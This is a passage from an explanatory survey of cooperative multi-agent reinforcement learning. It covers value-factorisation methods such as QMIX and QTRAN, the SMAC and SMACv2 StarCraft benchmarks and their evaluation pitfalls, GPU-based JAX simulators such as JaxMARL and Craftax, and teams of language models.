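| Both choose A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| Agent 1 chooses A, agent 2 chooses B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Agent 1 chooses B, agent 2 chooses A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Both choose B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

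An agent that switches from A to B adds 1 to the payoff if its partner plays A, and 7 if its partner plays B. VDN has to use one number for both cases, and the best compromise is 4. The closest additive table is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, which is roughly what VDN learned. Its learned value for both agents playing B is 6.51, which is less than the 7 available in the safe game, so the first agent picks the safe game and the pair gets 7. QMIX gets 8 because it can represent the payoffs exactly. It can do so because B is the better action for each agent whatever the other does, even though the size of the benefit varies.

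QMIX also beat VDN on most of the StarCraft maps in the paper. On two maps with several types of unit, Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX needed both the state-dependent weights and a nonlinear mixing network to do well.

### When the best action looks worst

QMIX runs into trouble when an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, a paper from the Korean university KAIST, illustrated this with a game for two agents:

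| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

A could represent lifting one end of a heavy sofa to clean under it. The team gains 8 if both robots lift, but loses 12 if only one does, because the sofa topples. B and C are two ways of leaving the sofa alone.

Early in training, each agent's partner acts roughly at random. Averaged over the partner's actions, A is worth (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while B and C are each worth (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. So A looks worst, even though both agents choosing it gives the best outcome. A would become the better choice only if the partner chose it more than 37.5% of the time, but a random partner chooses it only 33.3% of the time. As each agent learns to avoid A, the other has even less reason to try it.

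QMIX learns about joint actions and doesn't have to average over partners, but its monotonicity condition forces it to rank each agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agent does. If agent 1's action A ranks above B, $Q_{tot}$ for (A, B) can't be lower than for (B, B), although the payoffs are −12 and 0. If A ranks below B, $Q_{tot}$ for (A, A) can't be higher than for (B, A), although the payoffs are 8 and −12.

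Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this game with 20,000 steps of random actions. It learned a value of −8.08 for each of the five joint actions that include A, close to the average of their payoffs, and roughly 0 for the other four. Its agents therefore leave the sofa alone and get 0, and VDN's agents do the same.

In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) blame QMIX's training objective, which weights errors on all joint actions equally if the data cover them equally. They present this game as one where even the best possible fit would pick the wrong action, but the arithmetic contradicts this. The values QMIX learned have a total squared error of about 320, while a table with 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else has an error of 288, also satisfies the monotonicity condition and picks the right action. It seems more likely that QMIX ranked A last early in training, because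 of its low average payoff, and then found the best fit for that ranking.

Their general point still holds, because Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) proved in *MAVEN* that QMIX learns a suboptimal policy in some games when all joint actions are equally common in the data. The loss can be small. In the paper's example, the best joint action gives a reward of 10.4 and QMIX chooses one that gives 10.

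### Three repairs and what they cost

QTRAN keeps VDN's sum but no longer requires it to be accurate everywhere. A separate, unrestricted network learns the true joint value $Q$. If the agents can see the full state, the sum then has to satisfy

$$\sum_a Q_a(u^a)\;\begin{cases} = Q(\mathbf{u}) & \text{for the joint action made up of each agent's own best action}\\ \ge Q(\mathbf{u}) & \text{for every other joint action.}\end{cases}$$

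The sum is highest at the agents' own best actions, and there it equals the true value. Everywhere else it is at least as high as the true value, so no other joint action can really be better. In the sofa game, Son and colleagues found that the two agents' values for A came to 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to the correct 8. For (A, B) the sum was 6.13, far above the true −12, but this error does no harm because it doesn't change which joint action comes out on top. (With partial observation, the condition includes an extra correction term.)

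They also tested a hunting game in which a team of predators got 1 point if two or more caught the prey together and a penalty if one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey, whereas a version of QTRAN learned to hunt.

However, the exact method needs a constraint for every joint action in every state. Son and colleagues replaced these constraints with penalties in the training objective, so the guarantee no longer holds. Their basic version never reached a positive score in the task with four predators and the largest penalty, although a second version with a stricter condition kept improving. Mahajan and colleagues found that QTRAN performed poorly on complex tasks, which they attributed to the penalties in the training objective.

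MAVEN keeps the monotonicity condition but changes how the team explores. With ordinary exploration, each agent occasionally takes a random action on its own, which rarely produces a long sequence of coordinated moves. MAVEN instead draws a random signal at the start of each episode and makes every agent's values depend on it, so the team keeps to one style of play until the episode ends. A higher-level policy learns which signals lead to high rewards, and a mutual-information bonus makes different signals produce recognisably different behaviour.

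Mahajan and colleagues tested this in a ten-step game where the best first move is difficult to learn and is rewarded only at the end. QMIX got stuck on a policy with a total reward of 10, while MAVEN found the best one, with a total reward of 13. MAVEN needs extra networks for the higher-level policy and the bonus. Its agents also have to agree on the signal at the start of every episode, even after training, which makes execution slightly less decentralised.

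*Weighted QMIX* changes how much each error counts. In the simplest version, an error on the best joint action counts fully, and errors on all the others are multiplied by a small number $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the error of the sofa-game table that picks the right action falls from 288 to 28.8. The other table's error only falls from 320 to about 262, because it values (A, A) at −8 instead of 8 and that error still counts fully.

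Since nobody knows the best joint action in advance, the method also trains an unrestricted network to estimate the value of the joint action selected using $Q_{tot}$. A second version gives full weight to any joint action whose value $Q_{tot}$ currently underestimates, since that action might be the best. Rashid and colleagues proved that, with exact fitting and a small enough $\alpha$, both versions always find the best joint action.

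However, $\alpha$ must be very small for the proof to hold. Its limit is inversely proportional to the number of joint actions. For the sofa game it is about 0.018, and for eight agents with five actions each and the same range of payoffs it would be about 0.0000004. The experiments used values between 0.1 and 0.75, and performance got considerably worse when $\alpha$ was too low. The proof therefore doesn't explain the practical results, which are mixed. In a hunting game with eight agents, both versions of Weighted QMIX learned to cooperate faster than QTRAN, and plain QMIX failed. On one difficult StarCraft map, plain QMIX with extended exploration did better than Weighted QMIX, partly because of the design of the added network.

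QPLEX also failed in the same hunting game, even though it can represent any joint value. Evidently, a method that can represent the right answer won't necessarily learn it in training.

### Value factorisation in 2025 and 2026

VDN and QMIX are still standard material, and the book-length introduction *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches both. Researchers are also still working on the problem in the sofa game. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with training that settles on a joint action that isn't the best. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) questions whether QMIX's central restriction is necessary. It argues that if agents mostly take the actions they currently value most, training an unrestricted mixing network may by itself lead to values that let each agent choose alone while the team still gets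 its best outcome. If this holds up widely, many tasks would not need the restriction.

Teams of language models have the same credit problem. One model might draft an answer, another check it and a third run code, and the only reward may be for whether the final result is correct. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies QMIX to such teams almost unchanged. Hypernetworks produce non-negative weights, and after training each agent acts on its own value estimates.

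*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) objects that monotonicity is hard to justify for language because the effect of a message depends heavily on its context. For example, a reviewer who insists on a change helps if the draft is wrong but does damage if the draft is right. This objection is weaker when the models take turns, since the reviewer has read the draft and the reviewer's values can depend on its contents. The objection applies fully when the models act at the same time or when training treats a whole conversation as a single step.

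COMA's question about what would have happened otherwise seems to transfer more easily to teams that communicate in text, because it doesn't require the team's value to have any particular form. COMA needed a critic partly because StarCraft can't be rewound, but a team that communicates in text can return to any point where the record contains everything the next model was given. The method in *The Trace Is the State* (2026) returns to such a point, replaces a message with an alternative, lets the rest of the team finish the task and observes the reward. This gives an actual outcome rather than a critic's estimate, but every alternative requires generating more text. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* describes naive comparisons of this kind as too computationally demanding for long texts, and introduces comparisons that need less computation and can often reuse what the team has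 already generated.

*COSAC* (2026) also estimates each model's contribution in teams that work in sequence, and tests its method on science questions and programming tasks. One of its smaller tests revisits VDN's difficulty with a game based on "exclusive or", where the right choice for one agent depends on the other's. The test checks whether modelling agents in pairs captures interactions that modelling each agent separately would miss.

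## What did the StarCraft benchmark measure, and what did it miss?

Before 2019, researchers in cooperative multi-agent learning often tested a new method on a small problem of their own design, and sometimes tuned the problem to suit the method. This made results from different papers hard to compare. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) offered a common set of tests, called SMAC. Most of the team, which included Whiteson and Foerster, worked at Oxford.

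### One learner for each unit

A player of the video game StarCraft II normally runs an economy and commands a whole army from above. SMAC keeps only the battles, and a separate agent controls each unit in the learners' army. An agent can see other units up to a distance of nine but attack enemies only up to a distance of six, so it usually has to move before it can fire. It receives the position, health, shield and type of each unit in view, but it can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. The researchers switched off the units' usual automatic return fire, so the agents have to learn to shoot back. During training, the algorithm may use the full state of the map.

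The opposing army follows the game's built-in script. The agents share a reward for damage, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, with the total scaled to a maximum of about 20. The official score is the win rate. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and ran 32 test battles in which the agents took no exploratory actions. A battle that ran out of time counted as a loss.

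Some of the 14 scenarios match equal armies, while in others the enemy has extra units. A few require a particular tactic. In *corridor*, six Zealots, which fight hand to hand, have to block a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings. In another scenario, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, have to keep retreating from five Zealots while killing them one by one.

Samvelyan and colleagues graded the scenarios as easy, hard or super hard by how well the methods of the time did on them. The final win rates they reported average 65% for QMIX, 53% for VDN, 31% for independent Q-learning and about 18% for COMA across all 14 scenarios. A hand-written script that sends the whole team after the nearest enemy averages 19%, slightly more than COMA, though the script ignores the limits on sight. QMIX won 69% of battles in one of the five super-hard scenarios, 49% in another and no more than 3% in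 each of the other three.

The team also released PyMARL, a code library with working versions of QMIX, VDN, COMA, QTRAN and independent Q-learning. Researchers could add a new algorithm and compare it with these five straight away, which probably helped SMAC to spread. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) counted more than 600 citations of SMAC. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022. In those papers, only one other environment, a collection of simple games with moving particles, rivalled SMAC in popularity, and QMIX was the most popular algorithm.

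### Simple learners catch up

The first SMAC results favoured methods that share information during training. A year later, a largely Oxford team that included Whiteson found that naive learners could do just as well on several scenarios. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method from single-agent learning. PPO maximises

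$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u \mid \tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u \mid \tau)}.$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the action did than the critic estimated, and $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action had a probability of 0.5 and did better than the critic estimated, the objective stops rising once the new probability reaches 0.6. Large policy changes based on one batch of experience therefore do little to raise the objective.

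In independent PPO, or IPPO, each agent's critic uses only that agent's own observations, although the agents share network parameters. IPPO beat QMIX in three super-hard scenarios, winning 80% of battles in *corridor*, 60% with six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, and 90% in the third. Without clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for this. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping makes the environment less nonstationary because the policies of each agent's partners change more slowly.

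They also compared IPPO with MAPPO, which gives the critic the full state, and reported much lower win rates for MAPPO in the same three scenarios (0%, 9% and 80%). But the MAPPO figures came from an anonymous manuscript, and a better-tuned version soon achieved higher win rates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX on 23 SMAC maps, with an equally large hyperparameter search for each. The best MAPPO version's median win rate matched or exceeded QMIX's on every map, and IPPO's did so on 21.

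QMIX also improved when Hu, Harding and colleagues at National Taiwan University changed settings unrelated to how it divides up the team's value (*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), let the agents explore for longer and enlarged the networks. In *corridor*, their tuning took QMIX from 0% to 100%.

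The table gives win rates, in per cent, for the five super-hard scenarios.

| Scenario | QMIX, Samvelyan and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Hu and colleagues | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Zealots v. 24 Zerglings (*corridor*) | 1 | 84.4 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6 Hydralisks v. 8 Zealots | 3 | 9.4 | 93 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v. 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 2 | 82.8 | 93 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
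| 27 Marines v. 30 Marines | 49 | 39.1 | 100 | 69.5 | 93.8 |
| Mixed squad of 10 v. 12 | 69 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.7 | 90.6 |

The studies summarised their runs differently, so small differences between their scores mean little. But QMIX's score with six Hydralisks ranges from 3% to 93% across the studies, a wider gap than most papers report between a new method and an old one. Beating a poorly tuned QMIX is therefore very weak evidence that a new method is better.

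Hu and colleagues then tuned QMIX and its successors with the same procedure. Plain QMIX averaged 94.9% over nine of the harder scenarios and a hunting game, compared with 92.5% for QPLEX, 91.2% for VDN and 90.5% for Weighted QMIX. Five runs per method are too few to establish a ranking, but the results show that the successors' advantage over QMIX had depended heavily on settings. Even VDN won 98% of battles in *corridor*, where Samvelyan and colleagues had reported 0%.

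None of this refutes the theory behind the successors. QMIX still fails in the sofa game, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO also fails in a hunting game with a similar penalty for acting alone. SMAC doesn't seem to contain this difficulty. The researchers suggest that agents in a battle can break one hard act of coordination into a series of easier ones. For instance, a Marine doesn't have to guess which enemy its teammates will attack if it can join in a moment after they open fire.

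SMAC also makes the critic's extra information look less useful than it can be. IPPO and MAPPO scored about the same on most maps, but Yu and colleagues found a clear gap between them as teams grew in the card game Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO averaged 20.8.

### Winning almost blind

Ellis and colleagues, again mostly from Oxford, found a more basic problem. SMAC's armies always start with the same units in the same places, and the built-in script is predictable, so a team might win by memorising a sequence of moves. To test this, they trained *open-loop* policies, which receive the time step and the agent's number but no information about allies or enemies.

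In four scenarios, an open-loop version of MAPPO did as well as the normal version. With 27 Marines against 30, it did clearly worse but still won often. With two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, but open-loop QMIX did well. At least one of the two open-loop methods learned a good policy in all but four scenarios.

According to an appendix, these agents also received the list of currently allowed actions. Since a unit can attack only enemies within range, the list shows which enemies are close. The agents therefore had more information than the time alone, though still far less than a normal agent sees.

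In a second test, which required no new policies, Ellis and colleagues trained a network to predict the Q-values of an already trained QMIX team, with every feature of the battle hidden from the network. How long the battle had lasted was nearly enough to predict how well it was going, with a typical error of 5–10% of the average Q-value for most of an episode and about 15% at its peak.

### What SMACv2 changed

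SMACv2 generates a new battle for every episode. In a typical scenario for the Terran faction, each unit has a 45% chance of being a Marine, 45% of being a Marauder and 10% of being a Medivac, which heals others. The learners start either at random positions on one side, with the enemy in mirrored positions, or in the centre, surrounded by enemies. Sight and attack ranges now follow the real game instead of being the same for every unit, except that hand-to-hand fighters have a minimum attack range of two. The benchmark has 15 scenarios, each with 5 to 20 learners. The odds are the same in training and testing, so the test battles are new to the agents but similar in kind to those they trained on.

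Ellis and colleagues ran each method three times per scenario, for 10 million steps each time. The open-loop policy failed in every scenario. QMIX and MAPPO, which had scored almost perfectly on most of SMAC, had "roughly even" win rates against armies of equal size and very low ones against larger armies, especially with 20 units against 23. QMIX generally did slightly better than MAPPO, though MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. IPPO again nearly matched MAPPO, so giving the critic the full state was still little help in the new battles.

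Random starts alone don't force agents to rely on one another's information. On SMAC, an agent can see further than it can shoot, and the armies start close together, so it can usually see for itself what it needs to know. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can keep seeing it. The others have to infer the enemy's position from their teammates' actions. The researchers also removed the list of allowed actions, which would have revealed hidden enemies. QMIX and MAPPO nearly solved some of these battles when all agents could see normally, but struggled to reach even modest scores when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it. Giving the other agents a 50% chance of seeing each enemy barely helped.

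### How should researchers compare methods?

A better benchmark can still produce misleading comparisons if researchers choose their tests freely. Gorsane and colleagues found that QMIX was clearly better than VDN over all 14 scenarios in the original SMAC data. When they picked just six, using the common method of taking two from each level of difficulty, QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN appeared to need less experience to learn. The lead also disappears in Samvelyan and colleagues' final win rates, where VDN averages 59% over those six scenarios and QMIX 58%. There are 3,003 ways to choose six scenarios from 14, so an author who looks at the results first has many chances to find a favourable set.

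Gorsane and colleagues also found that a third of the papers gave no proper estimate of uncertainty. Reported QMIX scores on the same map differed widely, even between papers that used the same game version and trained for the same time. By 2021 the best published win rates on most of the popular maps were close to 100%, so a better method could score only slightly higher. Whiteson had warned in 2011 that researchers might tune their algorithms to a benchmark and neglect everything else.

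Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard protocol with fixed sets of maps, full reporting of settings and confidence intervals. Ellis and colleagues recommend using several benchmarks, because a flaw in one can affect all its scenarios. The second recommendation seems more important for SMAC, because a fixed set of maps would have prevented cherry-picking but wouldn't have revealed that agents could win many of the battles from memory.

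Long training times make both remedies harder to apply. One SMAC training run took 8 to 16 hours on a single graphics card, so five runs of one method on all 14 scenarios needed 560 to 1,120 hours. SMAX, a later imitation of SMAC, is much faster.

### SMAC and SMACv2 in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both SMAC and SMACv2, often together. *DLM* (2026) uses them as its main benchmarks for language models that learn team decisions from recorded data. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls SMAC a standard testbed and uses both versions to test robustness. The choice of maps varies. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) uses five SMAC maps and three from SMACv2, while *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three SMACv2 scenarios, all with five units on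 each side.

Statistical practice has improved in some papers. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a new way to divide credit and tests whether each difference from the best method is statistically significant. It reports its clearest gains on SMACv2.

Scenario names still cause confusion. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) covers nearly 20 maps, compared with 4 to 11 in the earlier papers it lists. But it keeps the old SMAC names for maps that it runs with SMACv2's random starts, so a reader could easily compare its scores with results from a different task. *Shapley Machine* (2025), on cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, describes "3s5z" as three Stalkers against five Zealots, but in the 2019 list the name means three Stalkers and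 five Zealots on each side.

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) shows how much the usual reward helps. With sparse rewards, IPPO won no battles on a map with three Marines a side, where Yu and colleagues had reported a 100% win rate. On SMACv2, the paper's text reports some success for IPPO, but a figure caption gives its win rate as effectively zero.

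Some researchers have built new battles to fill particular gaps in the benchmark. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMACv2 alongside SMAC-Comm, whose scenarios emphasize communication. In one, the learners control a flying scout and ten Banelings, which attack by exploding, against a single enemy.

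## What changed when the simulated environments moved onto graphics processors?

Training on SMAC was slow partly because researchers split the work between two kinds of processor. The neural networks ran on a graphics processor (GPU), which performs the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. The game ran on the computer's ordinary processor (CPU), which has far fewer cores. At every step, the computer copied the agents' observations to the GPU, calculated their actions there and copied the actions back before the game could continue, and the GPU was idle much of the time.

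In his talk *Reinforcement Learning at the Hyperscale*, Foerster gave the example of the card game Hanabi, where training one agent for 100 million steps took about seven days on an NVIDIA V100 GPU, or 165 steps a second. A later project reached roughly 12,000 steps a second on three GPUs, but this required writing both the game and the training loop in C++, with complicated code for handling many threads. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) add in *JaxMARL* that teams of agents are especially slow to train, because there are more agents and they need more experience when their partners keep changing.

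### One program for the game and the learner

The obvious remedy is to run the game on the GPU too. *WarpDrive* (Zheng, 2021) described a framework that ran 2,000 copies of a simple game of tag this way. But GPU simulators often required specialist code outside Python, the language most machine-learning researchers use. JAX, a library that compiles Python code for GPUs, made the approach much easier.

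A game in JAX is a function with no hidden memory:

$$(s_{t+1},\, o_{t+1},\, r_{t+1}) = f(s_t,\, \mathbf{u}_t,\, k_t)$$

The environment's step function takes the current state $s_t$, the agents' actions $\mathbf{u}_t$ and a random-number key $k_t$, and returns the next state, the observations and the reward. In a simulation of robots cleaning a flat, the state could be an array that records where each robot is and which tiles are dirty. JAX's `vmap` operation turns a function for one flat into a function for 4,096 flats by adding a dimension to each array, and the GPU then updates all the flats together. JAX can also compile the whole training loop, including the network updates, into one GPU program, so no data has to go back to the CPU between steps.

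Moving the simulated environment onto the GPU avoids transferring data between the CPU and GPU only if every other part of the training loop runs there too. The physics simulator Brax, for instance, ran on the GPU but drew its images on the CPU. *PixelBrax* (2025) explains that training agents from those images would have brought back the transfer at every step.

A training run is also a function that takes a random seed (the number that determines all the chance events in the run) and returns a trained network, so `vmap` can run a thousand training runs side by side. Chris Lu's PureJaxRL, a small collection of single-agent code that grew out of research at Oxford, uses `vmap` for both environments and training runs. JaxMARL, from a mostly Oxford team that included Lu, Whiteson and Foerster, extended the approach to multi-agent learning. It has eight families of environments, including Hanabi,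 the switch riddle and SMAX, a substitute for SMAC. It also has versions of IPPO, MAPPO, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning.

### Reading the speed-ups

The PureJaxRL figures below come from the project's documentation, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *PureJaxRL*. The other figures come from Rutherford and colleagues. The "particle game" is one of a set of simple games with moving particles.

| Task and method | Baseline | Hardware | Runs at once | Speed-up |
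|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on two small single-agent games | CleanRL | One GPU | 1 | 10 |
| PPO on two small single-agent games | One PyTorch run | One GPU | 2,048 | About 4,000 per run |
| IPPO on the particle game | Two popular libraries | RTX 4090 | 1 | Up to 14 |
| IPPO on SMAX | PyMARL on SMAC | RTX 4090 | 1 | Up to 31 |
| IPPO on the particle game | One MARLlib run | One GPU | Many | 12,500 per run |
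| QMIX on the particle game | One PyMARL run | One GPU | 1,024 | 21,500 per run |
| Training on SMAX | SMAC | NVIDIA 2080 | Many | 40,000 per run |

The largest speed-ups measure how many runs a GPU can finish in a given time, and no single experiment gets that much faster. JaxMARL completed 1,024 QMIX runs in 198.4 seconds, while PyMARL needed 70 minutes for one. The whole batch finished about 21 times faster than a single PyMARL run, and multiplying by 1,024 gives the speed-up of roughly 21,500. Training one team takes 130 seconds instead of 70 minutes, which is about 30 times faster. Ten seeds, a more realistic number, would take PyMARL 700 minutes if run one after another and JaxMARL between 130 and 198 seconds, a speed-up of 200 to 300 times.

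The speed of the simulators alone is also easy to misread. With agents acting at random, one copy of a SMAC battle between two small, equal armies ran at 83 steps a second, while 10,000 copies of the SMAX version ran at a combined 2.7 million steps a second on an NVIDIA A100. That is about 32,500 times as many, but a CPU can run several copies of the original at once. A single copy in JAX was slower than the original in five of the eight cases that Rutherford and colleagues compared. The particle game, for example, fell from 83,000 steps a second to 5,500.

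Training runs on SMAX became at most 31 times faster, a far smaller speedup than the simulator's. Training also involves updating the networks, and the updates have to happen in sequence because each batch of experience comes from the policy that the previous update produced. A single run therefore can't make full use of 10,000 copies of the game, and the published IPPO settings for SMAX use 64. Some of the speedup comes from SMAX being simpler than StarCraft.

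### SMAX is a different game

Nobody outside the game's developer could easily move StarCraft II onto a GPU, so Rutherford and colleagues wrote a replacement called SMAX. It represents units as discs on a flat surface and has no shields, no healing over time, and no Medivacs, Colossi or Banelings. The paper lists eight of SMAC's 14 scenarios, not including *Corridor*, plus three with random armies in the style of SMACv2.

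SMAX also uses a different scripted opponent from SMACv2. SMACv2's script always has the learners' positions and sends its units after the nearest one, so agents can exploit it by making it switch back and forth between two targets. In SMAX, the scripted units have to search for enemies using only what they can see. A team could in principle copy this script and win half its battles, so Rutherford and colleagues regard any win rate below 50% as a failure to learn. This standard is useful when the armies are equal, but it can't apply to a battle of 27 Marines against 30.

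These changes affect the results. The scenario with ten Marines against 11 is much harder in SMAX than in SMAC, and the one with three Stalkers against five Zealots is much easier. MAPPO clearly beat IPPO on SMAX, but Yu and colleagues had found little difference between them on most SMAC maps. A method's ranking on SMAX is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank on SMAC.

Some of the other rewrites are faithful copies. The team checked Hanabi by replaying 10,000 recorded sequences of actions from the original program, and got the same states and scores. JAX needs arrays of fixed size, so the number of agents can't change during an episode, and an agent that dies has to keep submitting dummy actions. Environments with very large observations are also difficult to run efficiently.

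GPUs suit some algorithms better than others. Q-learning's store of past experience takes up GPU memory, and training becomes unbalanced when thousands of games add to the store faster than the network learns from it. On SMAX, an average run took 10 minutes with PPO and 60 with Q-learning, and PPO also scored higher. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere later developed PQN, a form of Q-learning that has no such store and learns directly from many parallel games. According to the tutorial for Myriad, another JAX library, going from one environment to 2,048 barely increases PQN's running time. PPO's advantage in JaxMARL may therefore have come as much from how the older Q-learning methods used the GPU as from Q-learning itself.

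### Craftax, alone and in teams

Faster simulation also let researchers set harder tasks. Crafter is a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, and its standard test allowed agents only a million steps. In *Craftax*, a paper mostly from Oxford, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the game in JAX and made it up to 250 times as fast. Plain PPO then reached 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps, which took 51 minutes on one GPU.

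Since this version was now too easy, the team built the full Craftax, which has nine floors, 19 kinds of creature, and potions whose effects change every episode. A billion steps still take only about an hour on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. At the speed the researchers played, a person would need more than six years of continuous play to take that many steps. One researcher, who knew the rules well, completed every achievement after about five hours, but in late 2025 the best trained agents averaged only 18% of the maximum reward. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no trained algorithm had got past the fourth floor.

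*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) introduced two versions of Craftax for teams. Craftax-MA puts several players into the original game. Craftax-Coop has a Miner, a Forager and a Warrior who depend on one another. For example, only the Forager can collect food and water, and the Warrior can't make a stone sword until the Miner has passed on some stone. Training three agents for 250 million steps took 52 minutes on one NVIDIA L40S GPU.

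The agents learned some of this trade, especially with MAPPO, but most of them died of thirst or hunger. Going without water does no harm until many steps later, so agents struggle to learn which earlier action was the mistake. When the researchers added an immediate reward for gaining food and water and a penalty for losing them, scores rose noticeably. Extending MAPPO's training from one billion steps to five billion helped much less, adding only 2% of the maximum reward, and the agents reached the third floor in fewer than 2% of episodes.

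Al Omari and colleagues conclude that current methods struggle with exploration, cooperation and delayed consequences. That seems right for the methods as they ran them, but they took the settings for MAPPO and IPPO almost unchanged from single-agent Craftax. Given how much tuning changed QMIX's results on SMAC, better settings might raise MAPPO's and IPPO's scores too.

### Did research get faster?

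In *Deep RL and the future of AI*, an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2025), Foerster estimated that university laboratories could run experiments around 1,000 times faster than before. He said that researchers could now use a few GPUs to answer questions that had once needed a whole data centre. The estimate is rough and comes from someone whose group built many of the tools. The measurements above show that the speedup depends heavily on the experiment.

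That claim is most plausible for research where one experiment consists of many training runs. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Foerster and colleagues searched for a better objective than PPO's. They replaced part of the objective with a small neural network, trained agents with many variants of that network, and used evolution to move towards the variants whose agents earned the most reward. They then studied the winning network and wrote down a simpler formula with the same main features. Every variant needs its own training run, so the relevant speed-up is the one for thousands of parallel runs. In his talk, Foerster listed later projects of this kind, including learned reward functions and artificial training environments, and claimed that they would all have taken years with the old tools. Cost is still a concern, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*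 (2025) compares ways of discovering algorithms partly to make such research cheaper.

The effect on ordinary comparisons is less clear. Faster runs let researchers use more seeds, try more settings and test on more games. Rutherford and colleagues hoped this would help with the poor evaluation documented by Gorsane and colleagues, who found that half of the papers used only one environment. Rutherford's team and Matthews's team each ran ten seeds per task, but Al Omari and colleagues ran only three, the same number that Ellis and colleagues had used for SMACv2 on the slow StarCraft engine. Researchers can use the extra speed for longer runs and harder games instead of more reliable statistics.

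The tools spread. By August 2024, PureJaxRL had 655 stars and 54 forks on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. JaxMARL's PPO code and the Craftax experiments both build on it. *rejax* (Liesen, Lu and Lange, 2024) is a related library, and *Jaxnasium* (2026), which supports environments from several collections, cites the paper behind PureJaxRL. Other researchers have also used the environments. For instance, *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the JAX version of Crafter. This uptake shows that people found the software useful, but it doesn't measure whether they made discoveries sooner.

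### When the agent is a language model

Simulator speed matters much less when a large language model chooses the actions. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), the model receives a description of the Crafter world at each step and writes its next action as text. If the model took one second per step and the game took a hundredth of a second to advance, making the game 1,000 times as fast would save about 1% of the total time.

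Games can still be useful to language-model researchers because a program can check whether the player succeeded. Google's *GRL* (2025) describes the shortage of environments with verifiable rewards as a primary bottleneck in training language models by reinforcement learning.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) introduces ALEM, a JAX benchmark with rules similar to Craftax's, in which language agents explore, trade, fight and communicate. In its hardest coordination setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the performance of conventional multi-agent learners trained for a billion steps, without any training on the task itself. A fast simulator makes it practical to train those learners for comparison, but they may be a weak baseline because such methods did poorly in Craftax-Coop.

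GPT-5.4 did well on ALEM's basic survival tasks but much worse on coordination. Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. Teams of different models made more progress on the basic tasks than teams of identical models, but coordinated less well.

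## Can a self-interested agent steer other learners towards cooperation?

QMIX, COMA and most of the StarCraft research assume that all agents share one reward. When agents have separate rewards, an engineer often controls only one of them and can't choose what the others want. But if the others learn from experience, that one agent's behaviour is part of their experience and affects what they learn. *Opponent shaping* means choosing actions or updates with regard to this effect. ("Opponent" covers any other player, even one with mostly similar interests.)

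### Why naive learners defect

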